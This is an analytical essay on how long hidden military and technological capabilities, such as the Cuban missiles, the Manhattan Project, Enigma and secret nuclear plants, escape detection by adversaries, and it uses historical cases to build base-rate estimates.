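# How long a concealed military or technological capability can still surprise an adversary

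## What counts as surprise, and the four events that end it

Strategic surprise is an unexpected act or capability that overturns an adversary's planning assumptions and forces a major response. States prepare such surprises by hiding that a weapon, technique or technology exists, how well it performs, or how soon it will be ready. Anything hidden in one of these ways is a concealed capability. The adversary searches for it with satellites, intercepts, spies and public records, and usually finds something eventually. How long that takes affects whether secrecy is worthwhile for the owner and how much hidden strength the adversary should plan for.

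An attack can surprise by its time and place, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did in 1941, but that kind of secrecy ends when the attack begins. A capability can stay hidden through years of peace, and its owner may never use it. How long a surprise can last is therefore mainly a question about capabilities.

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, draws on past cases to set four criteria for calling a surprise strategic. The first is who holds the new capability, usually a rival state. The second is that the person surprised must be a decision-maker responsible for policy in the field. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 met this test in 2025, although researchers had been able to see its makers' progress. Third, the surprise must deeply disrupt at least one domain. Fourth, it must warrant a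 major response, such as new institutions or a large shift of money. The paper describes technological surprises of this kind as developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and so require a major response.

Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that, under the last criterion, policymakers partly decide whether a surprise is strategic by how they react to it. At the end of August 1962, American officials learned that the Soviet Union was putting anti-aircraft missiles into Cuba, which they had foreseen, and they treated the news as a problem to handle in due course. In mid-October they learned of ballistic missiles there that could reach the United States, and they treated that as a crisis. Any list of historical surprises therefore partly reflects how governments reacted, and it is likely to omit hidden capabilities that the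 surprised governments treated as minor.

The owner of a technology usually hides how it will be used or when it will be fielded, rather than the fact that it exists. The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, traced capability surprise to three sources: new technology, faster fielding than expected, and new uses of existing equipment. In the supporting volume, *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, John and Stein (2010) observe that armed forces are rarely surprised that a technology exists. More often, an opponent uses something old in a new way or fields something sooner than expected. Cuba fits this pattern well, because Washington already knew the Soviet missiles but had not expected Moscow to dare to place them so close.

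Warning is information about a threatening act or capability that reaches a decision-maker early enough for preparation. A government can have warning and still be surprised. The Defense Science Board reviewed half a century of cases and found that someone had foreseen nearly every one, but that the forecast did not stand out among hundreds of others or was easier to ignore than to act on. Hindsight makes this finding easier to reach, since with enough forecasts in circulation one will match almost any event. Still, the finding means that the first correct warning is not a reliable date for the end of a surprise.

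### The four events

Detection happens when the adversary first collects evidence that the owner is hiding something. Identification follows when the adversary's analysts correctly work out what the capability is and how strong it is. Acceptance comes when its decision-makers believe the analysis enough to act on it. A countermeasure is a change in forces, procedures or technology that removes most of the capability's advantage.

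Different people bring about each of the four events, and each group can fail or be slow independently of the others. Detection requires a camera, an antenna or an informant in the right place. Identification requires an analyst who has something to compare the evidence with. Acceptance depends on what a president or minister already believes and whom he trusts, and the countermeasure depends on engineering, money and sometimes diplomacy. The question of how long a secret lasts therefore has at least four answers, which may differ widely, and the useful one depends on what the owner wants. An owner who needs a programme to stay unknown should look at the time to detection. One who is content for the adversary to know of the programme but misjudge it should look at the time to identification. For use in war, the time to a countermeasure matters most, because a weapon that the other side fully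 understands but cannot yet stop keeps much of its value.

The four events usually happen in this order, but not always. Officials sometimes believe in a capability before anyone has evidence of it, and a defender can have the countermeasure ready before detecting anything. The Defense Science Board's list of cases includes the quieting of Soviet submarines. The United States missed the use of foreign technology but had prepared anyway because it expected quieter submarines in general.

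The lifetime of surprise runs from a capability's first usable form until acceptance and countermeasure leave little to gain from surprise. The choice of starting point can change the measured lifetime a great deal, as the Cuban dates show.

### Cuba, 1962

*CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962) gives the fullest record of the dates. It is an internal review for the CIA's director, finished four weeks after the missiles were discovered. Lehman is frank about the agency's mistakes, but his covering note mentions his attempt "to write around the President's role" in one passage, so the review is best read alongside later work.

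Lehman reasons that Moscow must have decided on the deployment by the spring. American intelligence later found only one trace of the preparations, an intercepted personal message of 11 April to a Russian in Cuba who had earlier been at a Soviet missile test range. Nobody thought it solid enough to report. The first ships of the build-up docked between 26 and 29 July. The Americans spotted some of them on the way through routine tracking of Soviet shipping, and on 9 August the CIA told the president that about 32 ships were involved, at least half of them probably carrying arms. From mid-August, agents in Cuba and refugees from the island described construction work and equipment. On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, photographed launch sites for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960.

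By the end of August, Washington had detected a build-up and identified the defensive part of it. The ballistic missiles had not yet arrived. Lehman thinks that the first equipment for them came on the freighter *Omsk*, which reached the port of Mariel on 7 or 8 September, and that trucks moved it inland by night. Soviet and Russian accounts roughly agree. The Moscow Times (2017), reporting on Russian Defence Ministry data, gives 9 September for the first missiles. Statsenko (2022), the after-action report of a Soviet missile commander, names Mariel and Casilda as the unloading ports, the same two that Lehman inferred.

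On 12 September an observer in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas and later, under questioning, likened them to the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile. The CIA circulated this report on 21 September, a day after an agent's report of talk about "mobile ramps for intermediate range rockets". On 17 September another observer saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, but that news did not arrive until the 27th. Reports were slow because agents had to use secret writing, and refugees had to decide to leave, find a way out and reach an interrogation centre near Miami.

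Analysts had good reason to hesitate over such stories. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before January 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. In September 1962, the agency circulated 882 reports on events inside Cuba. A large share of them concerned the defensive missiles, which untrained observers could hardly tell from offensive ones. Even so, analysts matched the two convoy sightings and drew up a request between 1 and 3 October for photographs of the San Cristóbal area.

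On 10 September, after one U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba. Officials settled on four shorter flights that avoided known SA-2 sites, and therefore the places where the ballistic missiles were going. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, blames this decision for a delay of about a month in photographing the missiles. The dates roughly support him. According to Lehman, a camera could have caught missile equipment at San Cristóbal from 17 September, and the flight that did so took place 27 days later, on 14 October. But caution does not explain the whole delay, because the four flights took 26 days to complete and the weather was bad over the remaining areas on 20 of those days. Holland replies that anyone could have foreseen the autumn weather in the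 Caribbean, and that splitting the programme into more flights exposed it to more bad weather.

Once the film existed, identification was quick. NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (the NGA is the US agency for imagery intelligence) reports that eight cans of film reached the photo interpreters just before 10 a.m. on 15 October, and that they found the missiles that day. They had a known Soviet missile to compare the pictures with. Identification had taken longer for an unfamiliar coastal-defence missile at Banes, in eastern Cuba. A U-2 photographed the site on 29 August, but analysts needed until 14 September to identify the missile because nobody had seen anything like it in the Soviet Union. Identification also includes judging strength and readiness. In an estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American analysts judged that the medium-range sites, with four launch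 positions each, would be operational within a week, and the more advanced of two longer-range sites within six weeks.

Acceptance has the oddest history of the four. John McCone, the CIA's director, raised the possibility of ballistic missiles in Cuba on 10 August, and he pressed it on the president later that month and by cable through September. He argued that the island's costly air defences made sense only if they were there to hide something. Holland finds that the administration distrusted McCone as a Republican and a hard-liner. On 19 September, with missiles already on the island, the intelligence agencies agreed without dissent that a Soviet nuclear force there would be incompatible with Soviet policy. Senator Kenneth Keating spoke publicly of possible rocket installations on 31 August and of six missile bases on 10 October, but War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in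 Cuba* relates that officials were readier to dismiss the idea because it came from a partisan source. They had some reason for doubt, since McCone had an inference and no evidence, and in August there were no ballistic missiles in Cuba to find. The Defense Science Board files the case under "didn't imagine", which seems wrong because the president had discussed the possibility on 23 August. On the morning of 16 October, officials briefed the president with photographs, and within a day they had won the acceptance that McCone had sought for more than two months.

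The countermeasure was a naval quarantine and a bargain. Holland writes that Kennedy obtained a verified withdrawal of the missiles in return for a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to dismantle American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The documents in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis* and its companion part date the end of the crisis to 28 October.

| Event | Date in 1962 | Days after the first missiles landed |
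|---|---|---|
| First ballistic-missile equipment lands | 7–8 September | 0 |
| Detection (first sound reports circulate) | 20–21 September | about 13 |
| Identification | 15 October | about 37 |
| Acceptance | 16 October | about 38 |
| Countermeasure (settlement) | 28 October | about 50 |

The Cuban secret lasted between 13 and 50 days, depending on how one counts, or nearly three months counting from the first ships. Surprise in the strict sense lasted almost no time. If the American estimate was right, the president knew of the missiles before most of them were ready to fire. The secret also ended before Moscow could finish the delivery. In a General Staff schedule of early September, Ivanov (1962) planned for the last ships, with a missile battalion aboard, to dock on 3 and 5 November. That plan required hiding the missiles for about 58 days, and the secret held for 37.

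### Ways of collecting the evidence

Imagery from aircraft and satellites is the easiest way to identify large equipment, but it needs clear skies and a reason to look in the right place. A satellite pass over Cuba at the end of September 1962 produced mostly pictures of cloud.

Intercepted signals include messages and the emissions of radars and other equipment. They can reveal an intention before there is anything to photograph. But a fragment may mean nothing until later events explain it, as with the message of 11 April.

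Human sources are agents, defectors, refugees and travellers. They can see what is under canvas or inside buildings, and report what people say. Their reports arrive late, and many are wrong.

Physical measurement detects the material effects of an activity, such as airborne particles, ground tremors or heat. The U-2 that strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August 1962 was on a mission to sample the air, a way to collect debris from nuclear tests.

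Open-source intelligence draws on public or commercially available material, which now includes satellite images that anyone can buy. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that scientific papers, patents and trade give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is sorting them. Even a closed state leaves public hints. In late September 1962, for example, the Cuban Foreign Office told Western correspondents that they could not leave Havana without a special permit.

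Washington needed several methods to find the missiles in Cuba. It learned from shipping that something was coming, from refugees where to look, and from photographs what it was. An estimate of how long a secret will last has to allow for two methods together revealing what neither would alone.

### The steps of the estimate

1. Take a starting figure from how long comparable capabilities stayed hidden in the past.
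2. Calculate the chance that the secret survives, from the separate ways in which its owner can lose it.
3. Adjust for signatures, the observable traces that technical and open sources can pick up, such as buildings, tests and purchases.
4. Add the time during which decision-makers will go on doubting the evidence after detection.
5. Allow for the owner, who may use or reveal the capability before anyone finds it.
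6. For an AI system, ask first whether outsiders can find the project at all.
7. Then ask how well they can judge the system's strength, which its developer mostly measures in private.
8. Put these answers together into a range of dates for the end of an AI surprise.

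## Step one: how long past capabilities stayed hidden

In forecasting, a base rate is a starting figure drawn from past cases. It leaves out the details of the programme being assessed, because people who start with those details usually find reasons to think their case is exceptional.

The table covers nine capabilities. The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, takes three rows because the United States hid it from three governments, with very different results. The last column gives the time from the start of organised work to identification, which is how long a programme stayed hidden or misunderstood. A capability's lifetime of surprise begins only once it is usable, and is often much shorter.

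| Capability | Hidden from | Work begins | Detection | Identification | Public disclosure | Years from start to identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project) | Soviet Union | Spring 1940 | September 1941 | By early 1943 | August 1945 | About 3 |
| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project) | Germany | Spring 1940 | Rumours only | Not before surrender in May 1945 | August 1945 | More than 5 |
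| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project) | Japan | Spring 1940 | Rumours only | August 1945, through its use | August 1945 | About 5 |
| British reading of Enigma | Germany | July 1939 | Suspicions only | Not before surrender in May 1945 | 1974 | Nearly 6 or more |
| V-2 rocket | Britain | 1936 | November 1939 | June 1943 | November 1944 | About 7 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | United States | Winter 1942–43 | By 1946 | September 1949 | September 1949 | About 7 |
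| Soviet biological weapons programme | United States and Britain | About 1973 | 1979 | October 1989 | 1992 | About 16 |
| F-117 aircraft | Soviet Union | November 1978 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | November 1988 | At most 10 |
| Natanz enrichment plant | United States and UN inspectors | About 2000 | By mid-2002 | 2002 | August 2002 | About 2 |
| Al-Kibar reactor | Israel and United States | 2001 | 2005–06 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | About 6 |
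| Chinese extreme-ultraviolet chip-making machine | United States and allies | About 2019 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | December 2025 | At most 6 or 7 |

The Manhattan Project dates come from official and archival accounts. Most of the others are the dates usually given in histories and press reports. These were not checked against the original records, and some could be wrong by a year or so.

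### The Manhattan Project: one secret, three adversaries

The bomb project grew out of British work. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, Britain set up a committee codenamed MAUD in spring 1940 to study whether a bomb was possible, and a draft of its report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, in July 1941. In August 1942, the US Army created the Manhattan Engineer District to develop the bomb.

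By then Moscow had known for almost a year. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* dates the first Soviet intelligence to September 1941. The likely source was John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official with access to discussions of the MAUD report. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* says an informant in the British civil service alerted the Soviets within days of Britain's decision to go ahead, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, place the first reports shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. The details are less certain than this agreement suggests. The Department of Energy mentions a claim that Cairncross passed word as early as October 1940, and his denial in 1993 that he ever did. On any of these dates, detection took less than a year and a half.

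The Soviets also had a clue that didn't come from spies. Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, noticed that British and American journals had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

Moscow took longer to act on the reports than to obtain them. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* states that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought they were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into costly and useless research. Stalin began a small bomb programme only in late 1942 or early 1943, according to a note in the Wilson Center's Digital Archive. Even after that, Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, was still pleading with Beria for more support, citing the "colossal development of this work abroad". The table uses early 1943 as the latest date for identification because a government at war is unlikely to have started such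 a programme without a fair idea of what its allies were building.

The Soviet Union then began to receive more detailed information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had offered his services in late 1941, passed on British research and later, from the Los Alamos laboratory, the design of the bomb itself. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, made contact in November 1944 and supplied material confirming what Fuchs had sent. American security officers caught several other Soviet sources in Berkeley and Chicago, but the secret still got out. The device that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was virtually identical to the first American one. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought that test forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

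Germany had more reason to look and found almost nothing. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) reviewed the surviving evidence, much of it from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists after Germany surrendered and secretly recorded them. When the scientists heard the news of Hiroshima there on 6 August 1945, Werner Heisenberg said he did not believe a word of it, and Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, said he had thought a bomb was twenty years away (German History in Documents and Images, *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*).

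The recordings are imperfect evidence. Wellerstein points out that the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded, and that Kurt Diebner, who ran one of the two main German research groups, said very little. Some true information had also reached Germany. Heisenberg recalled an informant in Switzerland who reported a new American heavy-water plant, and such plants did exist.

The questions German intelligence was still asking near the end of the war are a better test. In early February 1945, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the White House that Germany had sent questions to a radio station that the FBI controlled but the Germans believed was their own. They asked where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories handled large amounts of uranium, and how workers protected themselves from radiation. Wellerstein reads these as questions from somebody trying to build a reactor.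 Whoever wrote them apparently did not know that the United States was already running huge reactors in Washington State that used carbon instead of heavy water. Germany had still not identified the project six months before Hiroshima.

The difference between the two adversaries lay partly in their sources. Hundreds of Americans gave secrets to the Soviet Union, mostly out of conviction, whereas American counterintelligence caught most German spies quickly. But the Germans also overlooked public evidence. Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940, the same silence that had alarmed Flerov. The German scientists believed they were ahead of everyone else, and nobody seems to have checked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, may have encouraged the mistake. His biographer Stan Norris, in a comment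 on Wellerstein's essay, describes how Groves used captured German agents in 1944 to send home a message about minor work at a few universities, reasoning that Berlin would believe a small effort more readily than none.

Japan heard rumours too, but no Japanese spy got inside the project. Japan learned of the bomb when the United States used it, three weeks after the first test.

The base rate for how long a capability stays hidden therefore depends on the pair of states involved as well as on the technology. The same project, under the same physical security, stayed secret from Moscow for about 18 months and from Berlin for more than five years.

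### Enigma, the V-2, the Soviet bomb and the F-117

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians broke it in the 1930s and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read their first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940. The German navy investigated its losses more than once and each time concluded that the cipher was secure. In February 1942 it added a fourth rotor to its U-boat machines as a precaution, which shut the British out of the Atlantic U-boat traffic for about ten months. The navy still did not know that the British had broken the cipher. The wider public learned the story in 1974 from a former British officer's memoir. As with the bomb, the Soviet Union found out more than Germany did, because Cairncross worked for a time at Bletchley Park and passed on decrypts.

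The German army began designing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, in 1936. In November 1939 an anonymous letter listing German weapons projects, including long-range rockets, reached the British embassy in Oslo, but few people in London believed it. Interest revived in March 1943, when the British overheard two captured German generals discussing rockets. In June 1943 an interpreter found one in a photograph of Peenemünde, the test site on the Baltic coast. The British took another year to establish the weight of the warhead. Some of their estimates were five tons or more until the summer of 1944, when wreckage from Sweden and parts from Poland led them to lower the figure to about one ton. The first V-2 still hit London in September 1944, because the British could not stop a missile in flight.

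Washington knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb programme but underestimated its speed. Houghton, in a study of American atomic intelligence, reports a consensus among officials, scientists and the military that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet test came almost four years earlier. An American aircraft picked up debris from the test within a week, and President Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. The Soviets had hidden the sites where they did the work well. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, records that construction of Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart to Los Alamos, began in 1946. American communications intelligence detected the site first, and a U-2 photographed it only in February 1960.

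The F-117 was an American attack aircraft with a shape that scattered radar waves, so air defences could hardly detect it. The US Air Force ordered it in November 1978, had it in service by October 1983, and flew it at night from a remote base in Nevada until the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988. Much had leaked by then. The defence secretary had announced in 1980 that the United States could build such aircraft, and hobby shops sold a plastic model of a supposed "F-19" that looked nothing like the real aircraft. Nobody without access to Russian archives can say when Soviet intelligence worked out the truth, so the ten years in the table are only an upper limit on how long the capability stayed hidden.

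### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. At about the same time, its leaders greatly expanded their own programme. They set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that gave military research a plausible cover and grew to employ tens of thousands of people. The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so the sixteen years in the table apply only to this new, larger programme.

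The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons program was an accident in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, released anthrax spores and more than 60 people died. Reports reached the West within months, and the US government raised the matter publicly in March 1980. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Nobody had a right to inspect under the Biological Weapons Convention, and American scientists disagreed about the explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government, found the meat story plausible. He was able to visit in 1992, and his team mapped where the victims had been on a single day. Most had been in a narrow band downwind of the military compound.

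Sverdlovsk counts as detection but not identification, because it did not reveal the programme's size or purpose. For ten years Western governments had little more than a suspicion and some satellite pictures of odd-looking sites. A plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like a vaccine plant from above, and most employees knew only their own part of the work.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to Paris on business and defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than British and American analysts had assumed, which included work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private the following year. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States that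 year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

This is the longest delay to identification in the sample, and it ended because one man, Pasechnik, defected. Alibek followed only three years later, so it would be wrong to conclude that the secret could have lasted decades more without Pasechnik. But it is hard to tell whether Alibek would have come if the Soviet state had not collapsed. A programme with tens of thousands of employees has many potential defectors, and it seems remarkable that none reached the West for sixteen years.

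### Natanz, al-Kibar and the Chinese chip machine

Natanz is a largely underground Iranian plant for enriching uranium. Iran began building it around 2000, and an exile group announced its existence in August 2002. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes a persuasive argument that American intelligence had already tipped off the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. If so, the plant was secret for less time than the public dates suggest. The starting date is also open to question, because Iran's work on enrichment went back to the 1980s. The delay was about two years for the plant but would be well over fifteen for the whole enrichment effort.

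Al-Kibar was a nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert, close to the Euphrates. American officials said in April 2008 that work on the site had begun in 2001 with North Korean help. The Syrians put the reactor inside a plain square hall, with extra walls and a false roof to hide its telltale outline. They left out the power lines and air defences that usually surround such a site. Satellites could photograph the hall, but for about five years nobody identified it as suspicious.

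American intelligence had signs of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea, and by 2005 it had hints of a joint project in eastern Syria. Analysts searched the region and found the building by 2006, but they could not tell what it was for. In spring 2007, photographs taken inside showed that it was a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, and Washington made the story public seven months later.

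By comparison, the National Security Archive reports that in 1980 an American satellite detected components for North Korea's own reactor lying near a large hole at Yongbyon, before much of the building had gone up. The Syrian disguise apparently delayed detection by several years, though part of the difference must be that Washington was watching Yongbyon closely and had no particular reason to look at al-Kibar.

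The IAEA did worse than the intelligence agencies. It learned of the reactor from them after the bombing and, according to Baker, took several more years to conclude that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria made the agency's work harder by telling it that certain suspicious material was for shielding hospital treatment rooms, although the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid.

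The newest case is China's attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits on advanced computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year, after roughly six years. Some of the engineers worked under false names. The prototype produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, and the official target for doing so was 2028. There is no public record of when Western governments learned of the machine, so this case too gives only an upper limit on how long the capability stayed hidden.

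### The starting figure

Seven of the eleven rows have a date for identification. The delays are about 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 16 years, with a median of 6. Two more rows cover secrets that Germany had not identified when it surrendered, the bomb after a little over five years and the reading of Enigma after nearly six. Dropping these rows would bias the result downwards, because both secrets were still hidden when the war ended. The median of all nine rows is about six years if Germany was about to discover both secrets at that point, and about seven if it never would have.

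| Delay from start of work to | Usable cases | Shortest and longest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 1.5 to 6 years | About 3.5 years |
| Identification | 9 | 2 to at least 16 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Public disclosure | 9 | 2 to 35 years | About 7 years |

These figures rest on little data. The nine identification rows cover only seven capabilities, because three of them concern the same bomb, and the Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Replacing two cases with equally suitable ones could move the median by two or three years. The detection figure is even less reliable, because several of its dates are only the latest by which the adversary must have known something.

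In these cases, surprise lasted either a few weeks at most or several years. Stalin knew of the American bomb before it existed. Britain had identified the V-2 fifteen months before the first one landed on London, and outsiders found Natanz and al-Kibar before either had produced anything. The American bomb was a usable secret from Japan for three weeks, and the Soviet bomb from the United States for a few days. Three other secrets stayed useful for years: Enigma for more than five, the F-117 for up to five, and the Soviet biological programme for perhaps ten. An average would describe none of these cases, so it is better to ask first whether the adversary is likely to identify the capability before it is ready. If so, little surprise will be left. Otherwise, the few cases available suggest that surprise will last five years or more.

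### The record of detecting secret nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the only field whose known record is complete enough to review as a whole. Baker reviewed it to learn how well inspection and intelligence had worked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons, declare their nuclear material and accept inspections. Seven of those members have pursued a bomb anyway: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None had a bomb while still a member. North Korea acquired its first several years after announcing its withdrawal.

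Inspectors can take little of the credit for this. The standard inspection agreements focused on sites that a state had declared, and under them the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, governments generally assumed until the late 1980s that their own intelligence services would detect any nuclear work wholly separate from declared sites. Iraq's enrichment effort, which continued until 1991, badly undermined that assumption. Baker judges that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

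States responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that a government has not declared. It has no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors there established that undeclared activities had taken place, but not exactly what they were.

Intelligence agencies have found most of the undeclared nuclear facilities discovered so far. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four states. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it did so mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In Iraq, it used special powers that the UN Security Council granted after the 1991 war. Its ordinary procedures did not provide the lead in any of the four. An estimate should therefore give much more weight to whether a capable intelligence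 service is interested than to whether inspections exist.

Explosions are far easier to detect than buildings. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Missiles fall somewhere in between. Russia developed a cruise missile in breach of a 1987 treaty, and the United States accused it of doing so about five years after the work began. Baker thinks this was soon enough, since the missile had probably not finished its tests and may not have been recognisable as a violation any earlier. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

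The nuclear record supports the claim that outsiders usually discover a programme before it yields a weapon, though not necessarily quickly. A bomb takes so long to make that a state can hide its work for many years and still be discovered before it finishes one.

### How the sample misleads

The starting figure is too short, by an unknown amount, because the table cannot include secrets that nobody has found. A handful of such secrets would be enough to make the figure badly wrong. If we count the two German rows as secrets that would never have come out, and add two more secrets that are still intact today, the median stays at about seven years. With a third added, it falls somewhere between 7 and 16 years, because only the Soviet biological programme is left to mark the upper end.

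Baker argues that the nuclear record has few such gaps. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on other states knowing about the weapons. Of the ten states that acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so, and several secret programmes became public when a new government took over. The argument is reasonable for bombs but much weaker for a method of reading an enemy's messages, which loses its value once the enemy hears of it. Undiscovered secrets are probably most common among capabilities like this.

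The sample also favors famous cases, because minor ones, such as a radar that the other side noticed after eight months, tend to drop out of the record. Leaving out these short-lived secrets makes the starting figure too long. The two distortions shift the figure in opposite directions but may not cancel out, so I think it is safer to widen the range on both sides than to correct the median.

Dates of public disclosure are misleading in a more predictable way, because they come after the adversary has discovered the capability. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* gives 2009 as the year Iran's second enrichment site, Fordow, was exposed. But Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* cites officials who said American intelligence had pinpointed the site, inside a mountain near Qom, several years earlier, partly from satellite pictures of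 the digging. According to Baker, Iran declared the site only after learning that Western agencies knew of it. An Iranian planner who relied on the public date would have overestimated by years how long the site stayed secret. For the Manhattan Project, the gap between the first Soviet report and the public announcement was almost four years.

Where only a disclosure date is available, as with the F-117 and the Chinese machine, it should serve as an upper limit on how long the capability stayed hidden. The bias also varies by country, because British and American archives are fairly open about what those governments knew, while Russian and Chinese archives are not. The sample is therefore better evidence of how long secrets last against Western intelligence than of how long Western secrets last against anyone else.

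### Choosing cases that resemble the one in hand

The full sample is a fallback, because a smaller set of cases similar to the one being assessed usually gives a better starting figure if the analyst decides what counts as similar before looking at the delays. Otherwise it is easy to pick the cases that give the expected answer.

In choosing a past case for comparison, the adversary matters most, as the Manhattan Project shows. It should have similar reach and a similar reason to look. The physical form of the secret matters next, because a reactor needs a large building of its own, whereas codebreaking or laboratory work can be done in an ordinary one. The number of insiders who understand the whole project also matters, as do their chances of meeting foreigners. Finally, the comparison has to cover the same stage. The Soviet missiles in Cuba stayed hidden for 37 days, but they were finished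 weapons being moved to a new place, so that figure is no guide to how long a development programme will stay hidden.

One measure of concealment is how long a state could build a secret nuclear plant on its own soil before American analysts correctly identified it. That took about two years for Natanz and six for al-Kibar. China began building its Jiuquan complex in August 1959. According to the National Security Archive, American interpreters had thought the site merely suspect until a report of August 1964, five years later, first called it a probable atomic energy complex. China tested its first bomb two months after that report. Israel's reactor at Dimona was under construction by early 1958, when U-2 flights photographed the work, and Israel at first passed the site off as a textile factory. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, the first special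 American intelligence estimate to recognise a reactor there came on 8 December 1960, nearly three years later.

The four delays are about 2, 3, 5 and 6 years, with a median of 4, compared with six or seven for the full sample. Four cases are very few, but they involve the same adversary and type of building, and their delays vary less than those in the full sample. Four years is a sensible starting estimate for such a plant, with a range of perhaps two to eight to allow for concealed plants that nobody has discovered.

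The Chinese chip machine is harder to match to a past case. It sits indoors, makes no explosion and depends on a limited group of specialists, so the Soviet biological programme seems the most similar case in the table. That comparison would have suggested a secret lasting well over a decade, but people who knew about the machine were talking to reporters after about six years. When the closest match is a single case, the analyst should return to the full sample and use its wide range of durations.

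## Step two: calculating the chance that a secret survives

The starting figure of six or seven years comes from very different programmes. An analyst who knows how a particular secret might get out can refine this figure by giving each route a yearly rate of disclosure and adding the rates.

Officials guessed at a secret's chance of surviving long before anyone calculated it. In 1969 the US Defense Science Board set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz, with members including Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb. The Defense Science Board (1970) judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to expect others to learn it in as little as one. Later in the report, the board gave a milder estimate, guessing that tightly controlled information stays secret for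 perhaps five years on average, but it warned against relying on more than one year for anything vital.

The task force reasoned that capable foreign scientists can work out many technical facts themselves once they decide the effort is worthwhile. Britain and China had built hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Spies could obtain much of the rest, as Soviet spies had during the Manhattan Project, and American officials and journalists often disclosed classified information. According to the report, nobody had ever hidden a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work.

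This evidence supports the claim that secrets get out more strongly than the claim that they get out within a year. Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1957, about five years after the United States, and China tested its own in 1967, about fifteen years after. The task force cited no figures on how long individual secrets had lasted. It also had a policy to promote, because it thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%. Its most useful observation may be that secrecy works best for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and worst for basic research. An adversary is likely to learn that something is possible well before it learns how to make it.

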